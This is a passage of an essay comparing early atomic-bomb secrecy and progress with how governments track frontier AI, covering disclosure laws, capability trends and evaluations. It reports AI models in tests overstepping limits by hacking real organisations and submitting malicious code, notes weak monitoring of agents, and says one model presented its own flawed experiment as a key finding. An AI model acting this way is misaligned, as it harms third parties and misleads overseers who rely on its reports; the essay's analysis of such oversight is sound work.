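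After war broke out in September 1939, French, German and British scientists stopped publishing on fission, but Americans carried on. When Szilard asked the Uranium Committee for help in April 1940, the best he got was an admiral's suggestion that the scientists censor themselves. He had already withheld his own paper on reactor design. That spring Fermi reluctantly withheld a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes graphite suitable for a reactor.

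Censorship became systematic in June 1940. Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley had just published their discovery of neptunium, an element that decays into plutonium, which, like uranium-235, can fuel a bomb. Physicists as far away as Britain protested the publication. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who chaired a small committee of the National Research Council, asked journal editors to send him every paper on fission before printing it. His committee circulated the papers by post, released the harmless ones and held the rest. Within a few weeks it controlled all American publication on the subject.

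Gosling's official history credits Bush with blocking publication that summer, but Weart finds that physicists ran Breit's system with no government participation. The two accounts are compatible if the government took over a system that scientists had already built. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, describes such a handover to Katja Grace in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014). Between 1939 and 1943, control passed from individuals who censored themselves to the journals, then to civilian officials under Bush, and finally to the Army. Most of the people who made these changes expected the secrecy to be temporary.

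Historians disagree about how much the early secrecy achieved. Weart thinks Fermi's carbon measurement might have changed the course of the war if it had been published. German physicists measured carbon wrongly, gave up on graphite and depended on heavy water, which they never had enough of. But Ord notes that Soviet physicists published the correct properties of graphite in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and the Germans seem not to have noticed. They might have missed Fermi's paper as well, though it would have been harder to overlook.

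### What the silence gave away

Once the Americans stopped publishing, a careful reader could notice the gap. Ord writes that in 1940 the Soviets realised the United States must be working on a bomb, because the names of prominent physicists and chemists had begun to disappear from the journals.

Other accounts date the inference later and attribute it to one man, Georgii Flerov, who had helped discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being struck. According to a 1995 review in The New York Review of Books, David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb says Flerov noticed that American journals carried no new papers on nuclear physics, concluded that there was a secret project, and wrote to Stalin in April 1942. The Linda Hall Library, a science library in Kansas City, also gives 1942 and says he was struck by two years without papers. The later date is more plausible for a firm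 conclusion, because Breit's system began only in June 1940 and a few missing papers that autumn could have had many explanations. Some Soviet physicists may have had suspicions in 1940 that Flerov took to Stalin two years later.

Flerov could tell that a project existed but not what it had found. Stalin learned of its findings from spies, who had supplied the MAUD report. The reviewer doubts whether Flerov's letter would have been enough by itself.

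Flerov's method would be hard to repeat with AI. He could infer something from the silence because physicists had usually published their results promptly and under their own names. AI companies stopped doing that some time ago. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report gave no details of the model's size, design or training data, citing both competition and safety. Officials learn very little from a company's silence about its latest methods, since companies withhold methods whether or not they have made a breakthrough. The lesson that outsiders can detect secret work from the secrecy itself mostly fails the transfer test. An abrupt change might still stand out, for example if several well-known researchers stopped speaking in public in the same month.

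### What an official can learn from a public model

More than a billion people use AI. ChatGPT alone had 800 million weekly users by October 2025, according to OpenAI. A newspaper reader in 1939 could learn that physicists were discussing a bomb but had no way to test the idea personally. An official today can give a frontier model a task from work, judge the result, and repeat the test with the next model.

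Using a public model gives an official a good idea of its everyday abilities but not of its dangerous ones, because companies add safeguards to the versions they sell. If the model refuses to attack a computer network, the official can't tell whether it lacks the ability or the safeguards stopped it.

A system card gives outsiders some of this information. It is a document, sometimes hundreds of pages long, in which a company describes the tests it ran on a new model, including tests of whether the model can help with weapons or cyberattacks. The company chooses the tests, writes up the results, and normally publishes the card when it releases the model. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, says the current standard is to assess single models at public release.

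Government testers can see more. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) examines models before release, as its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes, and can test them with the safeguards off. It did so with Claude Mythos 5 in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the testers asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. They deliberately allowed internet access, as was their standard practice at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In one case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project.

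Customers using the public version were unlikely to discover this. AISI's staff set out to measure the model's hacking skill, and they also learned about its conduct because they ran the same task dozens of times under conditions that a company would not offer the public.

### The models behind the product

A withheld model is one that a company has built but not released, or has released only to selected users. The best-known example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 but did not release generally, citing a leap in its hacking ability. Anthropic gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software. In June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

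Officials at least knew that Mythos Preview existed, because Anthropic announced it publicly. The company's previous risk report, from February 2026, did not cover Mythos Preview, so an official who studied the report closely in March would have learned nothing about the model, which alarmed people in April. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes the February report as an argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion even for those models.

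A model that a company uses only internally is even harder to see. On 15 July 2026, customers could not use Anthropic's most capable model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, calls it "Model 2" and rates it slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Companies have good reason to use such models before selling them, because a model that writes software well can help build its successor. In early 2026, METR ran a pilot study of the agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four companies took part voluntarily, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gives the findings.

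METR's later work shows how much an outsider's opinion can depend on access. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the internal version of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its makers did not intend. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A government analyst who had only the public version would have formed too favourable a view of that monitoring.

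Anthropic had the right to veto that review or remove any part of it, and did neither. For a second review, it gave METR extensive internal data and the right to disclose whether any redacted information had mattered to the findings. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, and it covered the models as of 15 July. Sixteen weeks is a long time for an official to wait for an early warning, even though it is quick for a careful review.

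The companies don't always know about their own failures either. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three cases in July. It found the fourth, from January, only in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

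*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on security, gives another example. Anthropic failed for eleven months to notice a gap in a classifier, an automatic filter for dangerous material, and had to revise its earlier assessment of chemical and biological risk. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thought the company had revealed much that it did not have to, including an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. An official who ranked companies by the failures they admit would rank the most candid ones lowest.

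### What the law makes companies disclose

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, directly addresses developers' internal use of their own models. It applies in full to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, they must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

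The office receives a summary of the company's own judgement. The Act does not require a company to announce that a new internal model exists or describe what it can do. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office may pass them to the federal government but does not have to. An emergency planner in Sacramento could therefore have a summary that a national security official in Washington has no right to see.

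Developers must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, but the definition is narrow. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury. A foreign spy could therefore copy the weights without triggering the duty, although on Aschenbrenner's argument this is the event most likely to get the government involved. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring counts in some circumstances. A model that breaks into a stranger's computers during a test, as Claude models did, does not clearly count if nobody is harmed.

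The European Union's AI Act comes closer to an early warning. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model passing 10²⁵ training operations, or of learning that it will, so the Commission can hear about a model before training ends. But the Act covers models that companies place on the European market, and it exempts research and development before that point. An American company that keeps a model for its own use may not have to notify the Commission. New York's RAISE Act, which is due to take effect in January 2027, will require companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

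The United States briefly had a rule better suited to the purpose. An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 required companies to tell the federal government when they were training, or planning to train, a very large model, and to share their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### How far behind the public is

Public products show governments that AI works, whereas in the early 1940s governments were held back by doubt about whether an atomic bomb would. Ord counts the fact that a bomb was feasible among the most important secrets of the war, because governments were reluctant to spend heavily on something that might never work. The Soviet Union expanded its programme immediately after Hiroshima proved that a bomb could work. Anyone with a subscription to an AI product can see that the technology works and roughly how good it is.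 AI companies still withhold their newest models, most of what those models do inside the company, and many of the failures.

The public was about two months behind on Mythos, or more counting from the day Anthropic's staff first used it. How much an official misses in that time depends on how far AI can advance in a few months.

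## Sudden progress in explosives, steady progress in AI

AI progress over a few months is fairly predictable, because most measures of it have followed a trend for several years. Explosives also followed a trend for about a thousand years, until the atomic bomb far exceeded it. A government that waits therefore faces different problems with AI than with the atomic bomb.

### A jump of 7,000 years

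A discontinuity is a jump in performance far beyond what the earlier trend predicted. AI Impacts, a group that researches how AI may develop, measures such jumps in years. Its researchers fit a curve to past progress, in this case an exponential, and calculate how long that trend would have taken to reach the new result. If performance had been doubling every *T* years and then rises by a factor of *F*, the jump is about *T* × log₂*F* years, minus the time that passed.

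The measure for explosives is blast per kilogram, relative to TNT. Grace (2015) illustrates it with tree stumps. A weight of explosive that could blow up one stump in the year 800 could blow up just over three in the 1930s, and about nine thousand a decade later. Blast per kilogram had doubled less than twice in 1,100 years, then doubled more than eleven times at once. At roughly 600 years per doubling, that jump equaled about 7,000 years of progress, the figure given in AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*. Using a straight line instead of an exponential, or leaving out the early gunpowder figures, still gives over 3,000 years. The next most interesting case Grace had found, a new class of superconductors in 1986, equaled about 150 years of progress.

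In cost, there may have been no jump at all. AI Impacts collected these prices, in 2014 dollars:

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Atomic bomb, 1946, cost of making one more | $16,800 |
| Atomic bomb, 1946, average including development and factories | $111,000 |

These figures are weak, because the cost of one more bomb comes from what the pilot of the Nagasaki plane told an admiral just before take-off, and the conventional prices cover only the explosive material. Still, they give no indication that the first atomic bombs were a cheap way to cause an explosion. The bombs made it possible for one aircraft to carry an enormous explosive force. An official who considered only the cost of destruction per ton would have seen no reason to hurry.

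Governments also had to make their decisions before the jump happened. Nobody saw an atomic explosion until July 1945, so officials between 1939 and 1942 had to judge a prediction. In 1940 nobody had made an explosive even twice as effective as TNT. The MAUD Committee estimated that 25 lb of uranium would have the effect of 1,800 tons of TNT, roughly 150,000 times its own weight. Only nuclear physics supported such a figure, and few officials could follow it.

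### Two jumps that people confuse

People often cite the bomb as a reason to expect sudden progress in AI. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, points out that the argument usually concerns the jump a single pile of uranium makes at its critical mass, from almost inert to a reaction too fast for the people who assembled it to control, rather than the jump in the table of explosives. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about AI, has used this as an analogy. A system might gain intelligence for a long time with little effect, until it is good enough to improve itself and each improvement helps it make the next.

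The atomic bomb was so much stronger than TNT because nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical reactions, and nothing in nature falls in between. Critical mass does not explain the difference, since ordinary explosives work by chain reactions too, though chemical ones. Grace considers whether critical mass might have ruled out small, weak nuclear weapons that would otherwise have filled the gap, but rejects the idea because physicists discovered fission less than seven years before the first nuclear explosion. Even if bombs had grown steadily stronger over that whole period, explosives would have made about a thousand years of progress in each of those years.

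Grace sees no obvious equivalent in AI of the move from chemical to nuclear energy. The jump in weapons therefore gives no reason to expect a similar jump in AI. The comparison with a single nuclear pile is a separate matter, and depends on whether AI systems speed up the work of making better ones.

### How fast AI improves

METR's time horizon is probably the most quoted measure of AI progress. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and computer security, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve for the model's chance of success against the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which the curve gives the model a 50 per cent chance of success. The horizon measures the difficulty of the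 tasks, not how long the model spends on them. When a model with a two-hour horizon completes a two-hour task, it usually does so several times faster than a person.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated that the time horizon of AI models had doubled every 196 days since 2019, and every 131 days since 2023. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Mythos Preview. METR had too few long tasks to measure horizons beyond 16 hours reliably. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks of about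 a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizon itself. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent, but a systematic error of a plausible size could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Some doublings are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The horizon on real research may also be far shorter. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that estimates based on METR's measure are 33 times what OpenAI sees in its own work.

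Epoch AI, a research group, instead combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that in late October Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, level with Claude Fable 5.1, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place. Less than a month later, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led the index, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026).

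The index climbs by points, so it has no doubling time. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) used a trend of 29 points a year for METR's graph of Anthropic's models on a related index. Two internal models on the graph were 1.6 to 1.7 points ahead of public models with the same dates, or about three weeks of progress. A withheld model can worry officials a great deal and still be only slightly better overall than public models.

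A smooth average can also hide jumps in particular skills. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks systems that control robots. Playground found no measurable progress on tasks that need precision from August 2025 to August 2026, but the leading system's odds on them rose 21-fold in the next three months.

### Mythos and the trend

Most people who speak of a leap in frontier models have Mythos Preview in mind. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) tests that description by combining about fifteen security benchmarks into one index and comparing the model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

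Most of those benchmarks test whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI could not tell how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. In May 2026, 21 large organisations recorded 262 per cent more serious flaws than at the 2025 level, but Project Glasswing had also provided up to $100 million in credits for searching. Older models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a program that other tools had already searched thoroughly, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

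Seven months is about one twelve-thousandth of 7,000 years, but that ratio overstates the contrast because AI's trend is so much steeper than the trend in explosives was. The British government thinks AI's hacking abilities now double every four months, down from eight, according to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*. At that rate, seven months of progress is nearly two doublings, compared with more than eleven for the bomb.

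Some of the surprise may also have come from watching only one company. Naam argued that Mythos broke the trend of Anthropic's own models but not that of the whole field, because Claude models had been well behind OpenAI's on general ability and were now narrowly ahead. Mowshowitz reports this in *Claude Mythos #3* and adds that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts the analysis is meaningful. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the government testers at AISI, called the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. That seems about right. Mythos Preview was early by a margin that matters to anyone defending a network, but other models were already progressing toward the same capabilities.

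### What delay does to an assessment

If a measure doubles every *d* months and a government takes *L* months to act on a claim after hearing it, the measure grows by a factor of 2 to the power *L*/*d* in that time. The American delay over the bomb was 24 months, from Sachs's first meeting with Roosevelt to Bush's briefing. Over a delay that long, the factor is 16 if *d* is 6, which is close to METR's doubling time for the whole period since 2019, and about 100 if *d* is 3.6.

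| Doubling time | Two months (Mythos Preview's lead over the public) | 16 weeks (METR's second review of Anthropic) | 24 months (the American delay) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.3 | 1.5 | 16 |
| 4.3 months (METR, since 2023) | 1.4 | 1.8 | 48 |
| 3.6 months (November 2026) | 1.5 | 2.0 | about 100 |

On METR's measure, a government that began its assessment when models could do a week-long task would decide when they could do a task of about two years. This is arithmetic, not a forecast, and the trend may not hold. Naam finds that the time horizon on OpenAI's internal research grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies. But even a good assessment would be slow compared with METR's trend. The MAUD Committee took fifteen months from its first meeting to its report, and at the latest doubling time, the length of task that models can do would grow 18-fold in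 that period.

Delay could make guesses about the German project out of date, but not the physicists' claim, because the critical mass of uranium-235 is a fact of nature, even though estimates of it rose from Frisch and Peierls's one pound to the MAUD Committee's 25 lb. The report that Briggs filed away in the summer of 1941 was just as accurate when Bush took its findings to Roosevelt in October. The Americans did lose time, which could have been disastrous if the German project had been as advanced as they feared.

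An assessment of AI usually describes a particular model, and developers replace models within months. This matters most for reassuring results, because showing that one model can't break into a certain network doesn't show that later models can't. If testers show that a model can, later models probably can too, so the result still holds as a minimum. METR's October verdict on Anthropic rested mainly on the models' limited abilities, and every new release weakens that reason a little.

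Forecasters have the same trouble. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of 2026, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40. Claude Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours in February, and by November the best models had reached a working week, near the top of the forecast range. Officials can partly protect themselves by asking for the rate of improvement as well as the present level, and by scheduling the next test when they receive the results of the last one.

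### Continuous value and sudden thresholds

Steady progress in AI might mean that a government that notices late loses less. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue that the strategic value of nuclear weapons depends on whether a state has them at all. Even the oldest and crudest bomb changes how other states treat its owner, which is why Israel and the United States bombed Iranian enrichment sites in June 2025. In their view, AI is more like aircraft carriers, machine guns and electricity. Its value depends on how well it performs, so a state with slightly worse AI is slightly worse off.

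The quality of a country's nuclear weapons mattered, as well as whether it had any. On Grace's figures, the best weapons of 1960 were about a thousand times more powerful for their weight than the bombs of 1945, and governments would hardly have paid for that improvement if one crude bomb had been enough. But the first bomb mattered more than any later improvement, and Horowitz and Kahn are right that no release of an AI model has yet had a comparable effect.

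A quantity that rises smoothly can have sudden effects when it crosses a threshold. Wiblin makes this point about Mythos in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, arguing that straight lines on graphs are compatible with huge jumps in practical effect. Adding uranium to a pile, for example, raises *k* smoothly. While *k* is below 1, each starting neutron leads to 1/(1 − *k*) neutrons in all, itself included. That total is two when *k* is 0.5 and a hundred when *k* is 0.99, and it has no limit when *k* reaches 1.

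Hacking also has a threshold, though a more modest one. If an attack has fifty steps and a single failure ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes about one attack in 200. At 99 per cent, it completes three in five. A similar jump may have happened on Cooling Tower, one of AISI's simulated networks, where Mythos Preview completed the full attack in three of ten attempts and every other model had failed all ten.

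Such thresholds are hard to predict from a score. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI ability has equal units in the way that a thermometer does, so a score can rank two models but can't show how much better one of them is. In the paper's example of scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero would be transformative, and raising it further would matter much less. Blast per kilogram does have equal units, so it can show that one explosive is twice as powerful as another.

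Still, a frontier model differs from a bomb. AI has many thresholds, one for each task, and rivals tend to cross them soon after the leader. The American monopoly on the bomb lasted four years, but Mantell and Stewart report that the best models with downloadable weights score about as well on security as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier.

Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence could be an exception, making AI binary by giving its creator a lasting advantage, though they call the concept ambiguous and unproven. The most likely route to it is the one in Yudkowsky's analogy. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) now provides some evidence on that route by estimating how much AI speeds up AI research at one company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*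 (2026), the company's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the difference, and METR observed no bottleneck that would stop that contribution from growing.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. dprkay thinks the published points fit a one-off jump with Mythos followed by a somewhat steeper slope. Cotra (2026) takes the other side in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, arguing that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. People can still follow progress at double the pace, unlike the reaction in a pile above critical mass. But the acceleration is the one point on which the nuclear comparison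 has gained support since Grace wrote.

### One alarming date, or none

After the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, no government could doubt what fission could do, and none needed a chart of progress in explosives to see it. An official who had followed the trend in explosives up to that day would have had no warning from it. As Grace notes, indicators of past progress are much less informative if the change is going to be abrupt.

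An official who watches AI's trends gets far better warning, but no particular day stands out as the time to act. Each month's progress looks modest, so the official can always make a case for waiting for the next model. By the time the total change is alarming, people have got used to most of it.

Mythos still provided a date. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in late March 2026 Anthropic was privately warning senior officials that the unreleased model made large cyberattacks much more likely that year. The public announcement followed in April. Yet IAPS saw a notable jump in Opus 4.6 two months earlier, which caused far less alarm. Wiblin thinks people had overlooked AI's hacking abilities, and Mythos made them notice things that were already becoming true. If so, Anthropic's decision to withhold the model and explain why contributed as much to the alarm as the seven months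 did. When progress is smooth, whoever makes the announcement has considerable influence over when governments notice.

Anthropic chose a threshold in advance for AI that accelerates AI research, but nobody can name the day it is crossed. Its safety policy sets the line at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, where AI is plausibly the cause. In the filing for its share offering, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, concludes from the same policy and METR's findings that Anthropic has already crossed it. The estimated speedup is twofold, but the range runs from 1.3 to 3, so the true figure could be on either side of the threshold.

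## Calculations as evidence, products as evidence

Before July 1945, physicists had no atomic bomb to show officials, only calculations, and Churchill and Roosevelt both acted on them. An official who wants evidence about AI can try a frontier model, which for many purposes is much better evidence than a calculation. It is worse for the questions that worry people most, because trying a model shows only what it can already do, whereas the physicists of 1940 could estimate what a bomb would do before anyone had built one.

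### From 44 tons to 64 kilograms

The argument about the bomb depended largely on the critical mass. In May 1939 Francis Perrin, an associate of Joliot-Curie in Paris, published an estimate of 44 tons for a bare sphere of uranium, or 13 tons with a surrounding layer to reflect escaping neutrons back. No aircraft of the time could have carried either. Perrin's group was thinking of natural uranium, not uranium-235 as Ord says, which is why the next estimate could be so much lower. In early 1940 Frisch and Peierls considered nearly pure uranium-235 and fast neutrons, and got "something like a pound or two". In July 1941 the MAUD Committee settled on about 10 kilograms for a bomb. The Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of uranium, enriched to 80 per cent uranium-235, although the critical mass for its design was less than half of that.

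The estimates for uranium-235 moved so much because the critical mass is very sensitive to the cross-section, σ, which is the effective size of the nucleus as a target. A sphere is critical when new neutrons just replace the ones that are lost. The radius of that sphere is proportional to the distance a neutron travels before it hits a nucleus, and that distance is inversely proportional to σ. Mass grows with the cube of the radius, so the critical mass varies as 1/σ³. A value of σ that is 2.8 times too high therefore gives a mass 22 times too low, which is about the ratio between 10 kilograms and one pound. Frisch and Peierls had to guess σ because nobody had enough separated uranium-235 to measure it.

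Frisch and Peierls's estimate of the critical mass was poor, but it was very good evidence because other physicists could check it. Thomson's committee could take their method, improve the inputs and redo the calculation without having to decide whether to trust two enemy aliens. It divided the research among four universities. The answer also didn't need to be precise. In November 1941 Compton's reviewers would say only that the critical mass was between 2 and 100 kilograms, but a bomber could carry any mass in that range.

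A number that others can recompute helps only if somebody recomputes it. British and German physicists made the same mistake about graphite. The Americans later told the British, but nobody told the Germans, who never found it. A calculation can also be correct but describe the wrong device. Uranium-235 absorbs slow neutrons more readily than fast ones, which made them the natural choice for a bomb, but the heat of a slow reaction would push the atoms apart before most had split. According to Ord, the American programme missed this problem and did not consider a fast-neutron bomb for two years, until the British explained it.

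### A cost that nobody could check

The MAUD Committee also estimated what a bomb would cost. Ord compares its figures with what happened:

| | MAUD report, 1941 | Outcome, 1945 | Outcome ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 in a bomb | 10 kg | about 51 kg | 5 |
| Energy released, in TNT | 3,600 tons | about 13,000 tons | 3.6 |
| Energy per kilogram of uranium-235 | 360 tons | about 250 tons | 0.7 |
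| Cost of separation plants | $20 million | at least $870 million | over 40 |
| Running cost per bomb | $1.4 million | about $97 million | about 70 |

The committee's physics was good enough to plan with, especially its per-kilogram figures. Its cost estimate was far too low, partly because two errors multiplied. The running cost of a bomb is the mass of uranium-235 in it times the cost of separating a kilogram. The committee underestimated the mass by a factor of 5 and the separation cost by a factor of about 14, so its figure for the running cost was too low by a factor of about 70.

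Laboratory work could not have corrected the second error. Physicists could measure a cross-section on a bench, but they could only find out what an industrial separation plant cost by building one. The cost also depended on the method. Engineers in America, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up on centrifuges during the war, but small teams later made them about 50 times more efficient than the other methods. Bohr had said in 1939 that nobody could make a bomb without turning the United States into "one huge factory". The committee's optimism probably helped its case, because an accurate estimate in 1941 might have persuaded the British government that he was right.

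The reverse is true of AI. Companies tell investors to the nearest few billion dollars what they will spend on data centres next year, but nobody can calculate what the models trained there will be able to do.

### Knowing that it can be done

Ord's point that feasibility was one of the most valuable secrets of the war follows from the same uncertainty. He compares the decision to build a bomb to an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays and only those who bid enough get the prize. A government that values a weapon at *V* and expects to spend *C* should go ahead only if it thinks the chance of success exceeds *C*/*V*. At Tizard's odds of 100,000 to 1 against, hardly any spending was worthwhile. The secret is only one bit of information, whether a bomb can be built, but once someone else has exploded one, the chance of success is close to 1 and the only remaining question is the price.

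The Soviet government got weak evidence that a bomb was possible from its spies, who reported in early 1942 that America, Britain and Germany were all working on one. All three could have been mistaken about whether it would work, but Ord finds that the Soviet programme began to grow that year, although it still had only about 20 scientists in 1943. Strong evidence came when America bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. Six days later the American government published the Smyth Report, which described isotope separation, reactors and the making of plutonium in some detail but left out implosion, the method of setting off a plutonium bomb. The government published the report partly to draw a clear line between what scientists could discuss after the war and what they could not.

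An AI company reveals the equivalent fact whenever it releases a model, and outsiders can often reproduce the ability with another one. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model worked backwards from security patches that had not yet reached users. By November, an official who doubted Anthropic's warnings about hacking in April could have asked an independent laboratory to run a similar test.

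But each release shows only what that model can do. No product has yet shown whether anyone can build superintelligence, the way Hiroshima showed that atomic bombs could be built. A government deciding how seriously to take superintelligence is therefore still in the position governments were in with the bomb in 1941.

### What customers demonstrate

Commercial demonstration is evidence of a capability that comes from products people use and pay for. It has alerted governments to AI much as the Frisch-Peierls memorandum alerted the British government to the possibility of an atomic bomb, but without an expert first having to get access to officials. Klyman and Piliero trace the questions that policymakers began to ask about AI to the release in late 2022 of ChatGPT, which gained a million users in days and 100 million in months.

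Paying customers are also better evidence than they may seem. A firm that keeps buying an AI service after the first few months has presumably found that it works, and has risked its own money on that judgement. Officials, too, can't easily fool themselves about a tool their own staff use every day.

Customers do tend to notice what is impressive, though. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about using AI, had early access to Claude Fable 5.2. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he describes asking the model for the most impressive thing it could make for the launch. It made a video that he thought showed the skill of a human expert, with no corrections from him. He calls the model "almost" AGI, counting only tasks that people do with a computer. It still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but Mollick finds the gaps harder to describe than before because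 they are no longer simple errors. An official who tries the model for an afternoon will probably miss these gaps.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI looked for those gaps systematically by giving models its own employees' work. The method grew out of a trial by researcher Anson Ho. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes choosing tasks that people regularly do at work, seeing how well AI does them, and continuing to check. The models Ho tested failed every task. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, expanded the trial into a regular evaluation. In the October round they gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, as Mantell and Stewart report. Staff marked the results by the standards they would apply to a colleague. A score of 100 per cent means that Epoch AI could hand the task over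 to the model.

Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led that round with 65 per cent. In November Hong tested six newer models, again graded by hand, and none met the standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65, a gap that an official would miss by looking only at Epoch AI's own index of benchmarks, where the two are roughly level.

The contrast with benchmarks is even sharper for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar puzzles. When the same model ran a pilot experiment for Epoch AI, it gave the models it was testing so little room to answer that 22 per cent of runs returned nothing. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

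Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. Benchmark designers prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and companies sometimes train models for the test. Real work requires finding out what matters and noticing when a result looks wrong. In the November round, the models reused existing ideas, stayed with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also rated their own output above better human work, so a government couldn't save money by having them grade their own work.

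The study has its own bias in the other direction. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 now usually gets it right in one try and the staff partly automate that step, so the average leaves out the clearest success. In November, two Claude models also matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. That fell short of the employee standard, but people pay for work of that quality. The 11 tasks come from one research organisation, so they are weak evidence about other workplaces, such as an insurance office.

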